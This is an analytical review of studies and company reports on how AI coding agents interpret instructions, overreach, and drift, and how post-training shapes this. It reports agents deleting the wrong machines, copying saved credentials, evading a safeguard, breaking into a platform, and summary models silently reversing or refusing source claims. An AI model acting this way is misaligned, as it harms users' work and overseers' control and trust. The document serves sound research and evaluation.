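A language model can also look for mistakes that users didn't mention. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) drew up categories of misbehaviour from sessions that Meta's engineers had marked with a "dislike". They had a model search for the same problems in 42,807 runs of the company's internal coding agent, sampled over five weeks. It flagged 16.0 percent of the runs for not following instructions and 6.6 percent for unrequested changes. The researchers required at least 80 percent of the model's flags to be correct, so up to a fifth may be false alarms.

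These percentages are shares of all runs rather than of complaints, so they don't contradict the 38.3 and 10.2 percent in Tang and colleagues' study. The categories also differ. Meta's "did not follow instructions" includes misunderstood intent and "excessive editing", and the latter could equally count as an unrequested change. Ignored instructions outnumber unrequested changes in both studies, but Meta's definitions may account for some of the gap in its study.

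Comparisons within the Meta study are safer because the definitions were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.2 percent. Their rates of unrequested changes were closer, at 6.6 percent for Sonnet and 5.2 percent for Opus. Engineers may have given the two models different work, however.

The Wink system monitors the agent and sends it a reminder when it strays. In one run, a user asked for a particular code-review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code on its own. After a reminder, it ran the tool. Of the runs that received a single reminder about straying from the request, 88 percent recovered, meaning the agent made progress and didn't repeat the problem in its next 15 steps. Some would have recovered anyway, but when Nanda and colleagues switched the system on for half of the live traffic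 for 15 days, engineers had to step in less often in that half. The agents could evidently follow many of the instructions they had drifted from.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used a much larger set of reactions to train coding models. Qwen-Plus, one of Alibaba's language models, labelled 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of the engineers' messages were neutral about the assistant's previous answer, 20.0 percent were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. When an assistant has done what they wanted, people usually move on to the next task without praising it.

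The researchers have separate categories for overaction, where the assistant does too much, and omission, where it leaves something out. This is useful because an assistant can reduce one by increasing the other. Execution errors account for 56.6 percent of the negative reactions and misunderstandings for another 21.1 percent, so overaction, omission and everything else together make up at most 22.3 percent. Overaction is therefore a minority of the problems, as it was at Meta and in the public logs.

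Qwen-Plus also judged whether each reaction was fair. If the assistant followed the instructions correctly and the engineer still objected, the reaction counted as negative but unreasonable. This keeps a model from learning to avoid correct behaviour, but it could also hide cases where the assistant missed a mistake in the instructions. If an engineer types the wrong file name, the assistant edits that file and the engineer complains, the complaint counts as unreasonable, even though a more careful assistant might have caught the error.

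### What companies report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests much like Lim and Neo's, except that they start from sessions inside the company, which outsiders can't see, and have a monitor check the model's reasoning for misbehaviour. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, took more actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, the same two causes that the sandbox tests suggested.

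One case from OpenAI's internal use closely resembles the backups example. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's account. The model couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

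The missing names were a good reason to suspect a problem. But the model had searched only one location, so the instruction may have been correct and the machines somewhere else. Even if the instruction was a mistake, nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that the user meant machines 5, 6 and 7. The correction therefore fails Lord Nicholls's test of substance, and because it involved deleting machines, the model should have asked first.

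In another case, a user wanted to keep a job running that tracked objects in images. When the job lost access to its files, GPT-5.6 Sol found saved login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation. The model understood the goal well enough but misjudged what it was allowed to do to achieve it.

Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. According to the passage that Lim and Neo quote, the model made rare attempts to achieve some version of the user's goal by getting around restrictions. In one case, it evaded a safeguard that blocked a version-control program.

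Moonshot AI's model announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot links this to training on long, difficult tasks but gives no figures. It advises users who need firm limits to write them into the standing instructions. This is sensible but not sufficient, because K3 sometimes broke an explicit rule in Lim and Neo's sessions.

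The number of cases a company publishes depends partly on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor large amounts of internal traffic, while Lim and Neo point out that many models with freely downloadable weights have no such monitoring. A company that reports no overreach may not have searched for it.

OpenAI's later results also show how much the choice of test matters. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, while Astra never did. But in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra still received about half as many flags for serious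 misbehaviour as Sol.

Even the halving is somewhat uncertain. Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's, and if its reasoning reveals less, the drop in flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI also warns that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

### What never reaches the records

A study based on developers' objections would miss silent repairs that turn out well. In Inguglia's gravitational-wave experiment, Claude Code corrected the numbering of the signal files without mentioning it, and the search worked. A developer in an ordinary session would have had no reason to object.

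Missed repairs are also hard to find, because Tang and colleagues have no category for failures caused by a mistake in the developer's own instruction. The nearest category covers instructions that are ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. They started with a separate category for inconsistent instructions but dropped it because it applied to only 0.11 percent of cases. Complaints include some of the failures, but not the totals needed to estimate a model's interpretive threshold.

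The episodes that Tang and colleagues discarded give some idea of how much overreach passes without comment. GPT-5.4's first pass picked out about 2,060 unrequested actions that the developer had not visibly objected to, and the second pass removed them. That is more than the roughly 1,640 overreach episodes that stayed in the study. Some developers were probably glad of the extra work, and others may not have noticed it.

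Developers can also reject an agent's work without comment. In SWE-chat, they deleted about 30 percent of agent-written code before saving the rest to the project. Some of the deleted code may have been unrequested, and some may have been bad. Tang and colleagues note that developers are more likely to fix a small bug quietly than to leave a broken constraint unmentioned, so the percentages in their study probably overstate constraint violations and overreach relative to faulty code.

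The worst sessions may be missing, because Entire's logs don't reach the public project if a developer abandons everything the agent produced. The success ratings that Baumann and colleagues report average 73 out of 100. They calculated that the average would be 66 if missing sessions made up 10 percent of the total and each deserved a zero, and 51 if they made up 30 percent.

The developers in these datasets are also unusual because they chose to install a logging tool and publish their conversations. About 16 percent of SWE-chat's sessions came from Entire's own project, and 69 percent used Claude Code. Between the April and September releases, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44 to 59 percent. Agents may have improved, but the newer projects may also have had easier tasks or less demanding developers.

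Individual incidents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol deleting the wrong machines after replacing a missing name with a guess, show that a failure can happen but not how often. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of lasting damage, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, sampled 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. At the same rate, about 7,000 of those sessions would have ended in damage that was hard to reverse. The true number could be far higher or lower, because most Copilot users never chose to publish their sessions and their agents had different permissions.

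## What training does to the reading of instructions

A log of a coding session shows what an agent did with an instruction, but not how it came to read the instruction that way. Developers publish documents on how their models should read instructions, but training is a separate step, and its results can differ from what the documents describe.

### What OpenAI asks for

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. A model doesn't have to follow an instruction it suspects is mistaken, such as one where the user forgot a "not". In such cases it should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences. Where the user's intent is merely unclear, it can make a safe guess and state its assumptions.

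"Suspected" is a much weaker standard than Lord Nicholls's "abundantly sure", but it also permits much less. Suspicion is enough to stop a model from following the literal words, but not enough to let it make a correction that would be harmful if wrong. In the backups example, a model that followed these rules would list the old backups with a note about "less", and would ask before deleting anything. The cost formula gave the same two responses for a reader 60 percent sure of a slip.

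The same edition says that the user and the model should share an understanding of what the model may do, spend and access. The model must keep to those limits, even if an action outside them seems to be in the user's interest, and ask if it needs wider limits. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, for instance, the model should offer to archive them instead, because archiving is easy to undo. OpenAI also wants models to skip trivial questions and assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want.

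OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models now need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new text, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users didn't foresee. One that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

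Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the new examples, some of which resemble the legal cases about absurd results. A user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should check once and order it if the user confirms. If the user asks for cupcakes for a child's class, the model should order them without asking. Read literally, the standing instruction arguably covers both orders, but its purpose applies only to the cake.

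In another example, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills of up to $5,000 without asking. One month the supplier's bank details change. The permission's wording still covers the payment, but the model should stop, because such a change is a common sign of fraud. In a third, the user wants a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

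Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The complaint fits the airline example, since hardly anyone would defend the lie. The friend's $10 limit for flour, in the study by DiSorbo and colleagues, is a harder case. If the limit counts as an agreed scope, a shopping agent following the 2025 rules would stop at $10.01 and message the friend. Most people in the study would have bought the flour. So matching ordinary people and meeting OpenAI's standard can be different goals, at least when the agent can ask.

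The revision also loosened the rule on controlling and reporting side effects. This used to be a root-level principle, which no user could override. It is now a user-level one, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so a user can explicitly switch it off. Disclosure remains the default in at least one new example, about comparing job offers. The model may apply priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it discloses the assumption and lets the user correct it.

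### Anthropic's constitution and the developers' guides

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says they should interpret a person's immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. When Claude fixes one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Many models did roughly the opposite in the code-repair tests, adding checks and features without being asked.

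Thezvi describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character. The two agree more about reading instructions than this contrast suggests. Under both, the model should infer intent and ask questions when there is real doubt, and neither gives a number for how sure the model should be.

OpenAI's April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 said the model followed instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which had inferred intent more freely. Anthropic's May 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models said they were trained to follow instructions more precisely. It advised customers to ask for the extra work that earlier models had done unprompted if they still wanted it. Both guides cover models that have long since been replaced.

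The guides also don't show what had changed. A model that stops skipping lines in a long prompt will seem more literal to its users, even if it is just as ready as before to correct an obvious typo. In the terms of signal detection theory, a customer whose old prompt has stopped working can't tell, from the guides or from that failure, whether the model's criterion changed or its accuracy improved generally.

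Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. To measure how closely they follow it, OpenAI samples a model's response to a conversation and has GPT-5 Thinking grade the response. This can show whether a model asks about an instruction that seems to be missing a "not", but it shows less about whether an agent stays within the scope of its task over several hours of work.

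### How a written rule enters training

A developer can't make a model follow a rule just by writing it down. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, one model criticises another's answers using a written principle, and the second model revises them. Developers then train on the revisions. In a later stage, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments become the reward. He et al. point out that both stages depend on interpretation. If the judging model takes "minimise harm" to cover only physical injury in one comparison and hurt feelings in the next, both readings go into the training signal.

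Their example of a liberal reading is an elevator that GPT-4 controlled under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. A previous passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. The second law required it to obey their order unless doing so conflicted with the first, and the model treated the rumour of a lockdown as grounds for such a conflict.

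The way a model reads instructions may come from the judgments used in training and have little to do with the published standard. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after each training stage, which outsiders can do only when a developer releases the intermediate versions.

### Summaries that change what the source claims

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They asked models to summarise documents, some of which contained claims that the models had reason to disbelieve. A faithful summary reports such a claim anyway. It can add a separate note that the claim is wrong, which is equivalent to a disclosed repair.

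The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each document was written in the style of an official report and presented a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair shared a template of about 264 words and differed only in the claim. For example, one might conclude that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and the other that smoking lowers the risk. The faithfulness gap is the share of summaries that are faithful for the claims a model agrees with, minus the share for the opposite claims.

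Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, faithfully summarised 99.0 percent of the documents it agreed with (about 931 of 940) and 66.7 percent of the others (about 627 of 940). This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest among the 22 model versions tested with a plain request. The smallest, 3.8 points, belonged to a version of the open model Tulu-3 8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning without safety data. This version was faithful only to the claim it agreed with in 70 pairs and only to the other claim in 35, so its gap reflects a slight tendency to favour claims it agreed with, amid a fair amount of noise.

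The metric treats refusals and silent reversals alike. Users know when they have been refused a summary, but a reversed claim leaves them believing the source said the opposite of what it did. Zahraei and colleagues define the problem as a silent one, but Claude Sonnet, the model with the widest gap, mostly failed by refusing. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, it refused in 46.6 percent of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent.

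The gap nearly vanished on moral, political and unsettled scientific questions, where models hold no firm belief. In tests that asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the gap across the 19 versions of open models averaged 30.6 points on safety topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics and 0.5 on these subjective questions. The models changed a claim when they had something to replace it with, rather than simply being bad at summarising odd documents. The vision-language models in the copying tests similarly corrected "prbolem" but left random strings alone.

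Asking models to reason before summarizing often made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap in faithfulness between documents it agreed with and those it didn't grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet's gap barely changed, at 32.1 points, but only because its faithfulness fell sharply on both kinds of document, to 42.4 percent where it agreed with the claim and 10.3 percent where it didn't. Sonnet typically used its reasoning to assess whether the source was credible, though it hadn't been asked to, and then often presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

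The most alarming failure, silently reversing a claim, seems to depend on the official tone of the documents. Seven models summarised 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation. With a plain request, they were unfaithful to 37 to 46 percent of the posts, usually by softening the claim. They silently reversed a claim only twice in 4,592 responses. There were no matching posts with true claims for comparison, so some of the softening may have had nothing to do with disagreement.

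### From imitation to preferences

For Tulu-3, the researchers could test the versions saved after each stage of post-training. The table gives the faithfulness gap in percentage points.

| Latest stage of training | Tulu-3 8B | Tulu-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | 23.2 | 31.4 |

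DPO increased the larger Tulu-3 model's gap more than sevenfold. It also raised the gap from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo-3 7B, another open model. RLVR then recovered about three points in the smaller Tulu-3 model and none in the larger one.

On safety topics, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9 to 36.3 percent between SFT and DPO, and silent reversals rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. Unfaithful summaries became seven times as common, but most were already silent reversals after SFT (about 68 percent, compared with 74 percent after DPO). Hedged summaries also rose, from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. The figures for this model therefore don't quite support Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible.

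Safety training, in which developers teach a model not to spread harmful claims, is the obvious possible cause. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B using Tulu-3's SFT and DPO stages, once with the full data and once without the safety examples.

| Training data | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Score on safety tests after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.7 | 21.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety examples removed | 8.7 | 20.2 | 48.4 |

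Removing the safety examples had the expected effect on the model's safety, but more than nine-tenths of the gap remained. DPO added 12.1 points with the safety data and 11.5 without it. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety topics and got slightly worse on facts and mathematics. Safety data therefore contributes to the problem on the topics it covers, but most of the gap in this experiment must come from something else. The researchers' term, "alignment-induced unfaithfulness", suggests one cause a little too firmly.

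DPO also looks less exceptional in this run than in the released models, since SFT alone produced 9.7 of the final 21.8 points. Going by these results, imitation and preference training both teach a model to override its source, and preference training has a somewhat larger effect.

### The proposed mechanism

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the pairs of answers used in DPO penalise the two errors unequally. If the raters or models that built the pairs marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer, training would penalise repeating such a claim heavily and misreporting it only lightly. The model would then generalise from harmful claims to any claim it rates as very likely false. In the cost formula, training would have set C_obey high and C_override low, which gives a low threshold for departing from the text.

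The researchers haven't shown that this explanation is correct, though it is a natural one. They scored their documents with Tulu-3's reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people would prefer. It gave the faithful summary the higher score in 97.4 percent of pairs on subjective topics and in 78.6 percent even on safety topics. The preference for faithfulness is weakest where the models are least faithful, which loosely fits the theory, but on average the reward model still favours faithful summaries. The researchers acknowledge this and add that another training method might have taught the models the same thing from the same data.

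In a further experiment, the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed claims counted as the better answer, then ran the DPO stage again. The gap was 10.7 points instead of 21.6, about the same as after SFT in the controlled run. Preference data can evidently control most of what DPO adds to the gap. This doesn't prove that the original pairs penalized faithful summaries, because training directly on such summaries would probably narrow the gap whatever had caused it.

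Adding an instruction to the prompt was a less reliable fix. Telling models to report the source faithfully raised the share of faithful summaries by a median of 8.8 points, but five of the fifteen models got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often restated a false claim and added a disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any knowledge, opinion or judgment, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of safety topics. Writing "just follow the text" in a prompt may likewise prevent a model from pointing out a problem.

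None of these documents contained a mistaken instruction. The request to summarise was clear, and the disputed words were in the material to be summarised. A model that won't report claims it rates as false might also be quick to "correct" strange instructions, since both involve replacing the words on the page with more likely ones. But it might instead follow a principal's instructions more faithfully than it reports a stranger's claims. The Tulu-3 versions are public, so researchers could easily test this by giving each one the same odd instruction in two settings and checking whether d′ or the criterion changes between SFT and DPO.

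### Rewards for constraints that a program can check

Preference training seems to have made models more willing to override an instruction's wording. Rewarding them for passing automatic checks could instead make them more likely to follow the wording, whatever it says.

Pyatkin and colleagues created the 58 constraints behind the IFBench ranking. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), they also trained models with RLVR on a separate set of constraints, such as required words or formats. The models got better at satisfying constraints, including ones they hadn't practised, but they tended to put the constraint ahead of the task, so an answer could pass the check and still serve the user poorly. To counter this, the researchers combined the check with a reward model's score for the whole answer.

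Suppose a model can write good answers that meet the constraint half the time, or clumsy ones that always do. If the reward is 1 for passing the check and 0 otherwise, good answers average 0.5 and clumsy ones get 1, so training favours the clumsy ones. Deducting more than 0.5 for clumsiness would give good answers the higher average.

Constraint training also scores every instruction as if it were written correctly. A model that asks whether "at least 25 sentences" is a typo earns no reward, so the best policy is always to follow the literal wording. Whether models carry this policy over to ordinary requests is unknown. Qwen3-235B's thinking version is more obedient than its non-thinking version on Inverse IFEval, which would be consistent with such a carryover, but the two versions differ in more than their practice with constraints.

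Tulu-3's RLVR stage rewarded correct mathematical answers and checkable constraints, and it didn't change the larger model's faithfulness gap. This is what one would expect if such rewards mainly affect what the checker measures. The same effect had a less welcome result when Ke and colleagues rewarded only passed tests. Code repairs got larger because the tests didn't measure their size. So RLVR doesn't make models more literal in general, since it can make a model follow a word count more closely while also making it less careful about how much code it rewrites.

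### Long tasks and overreach

Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's unrequested decisions to training on long, difficult tasks. The conjecture is appealing because it would explain why agents delete the wrong machines or hunt for credentials when they get stuck. If training rewards only finished tasks, an agent gets no reward for stopping to ask but is rewarded for guessing whenever the guess is right.

This pressure is stronger on longer tasks. Suppose an agent stops to ask at 5 percent of its decisions, in a training environment where nobody answers and stopping ends the attempt. It would finish a one-decision task 95 percent of the time, but a 40-decision task only about 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Asking loses the agent little reward on short tasks and most of its reward on long ones, so training on long tasks should remove the habit much faster. This depends on the environment, because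 if a simulated user answered the questions, asking would only take a little time.

The evidence for the conjecture is circumstantial. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly became more persistent and less likely to respect limits, as the conjecture predicts, but neither Moonshot nor OpenAI has published a comparison in which only the length of the training tasks changed. Ke and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence that rewarding success alone makes a model do too much, but their tasks were short, so their result doesn't show whether task length matters.

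An agent may overreach for several other reasons. Its SFT examples may show agents fixing whatever they come across. If raters prefer thorough answers, DPO would teach thoroughness. A more capable model finds more ways around an obstacle, so it may overstep more often without being more inclined to. The harness can also cause overreach, although it doesn't explain the difference between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra in Lim and Neo's sessions. GPT-6 Astra's clean result in OpenAI's test of authorised targets suggests that a developer can counteract at least some of whatever pressure long tasks create.

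To isolate the cause, researchers could train four copies of one SFT model by reinforcement learning, with the same harness, kinds of work and amount of computation. Two copies would practise on long tasks and two on short ones. Within each pair, one copy would lose its reward whenever it stopped to ask a question, and the other would get an answer from a simulated user and carry on. If task length alone causes overreach, both long-task copies should overreach more than the short-task ones. If the arithmetic above is right, the copy trained on long tasks without answers should overreach noticeably more than the others, and the other long-task copy should behave much like the short-task copies.

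All four copies would then need the same tests, on tasks they hadn't practised. Some tests should offer tempting actions outside the request, as in Overeager-Bench, and others should explicitly authorise wide changes, because a copy that had only become too cautious would pass the first kind and fail the second. The tests should also include sessions where the user only asks a question. If a copy edits files in those sessions, where there is no task to finish, its training must have changed how it interprets requests as well as how persistently it tries to complete tasks.
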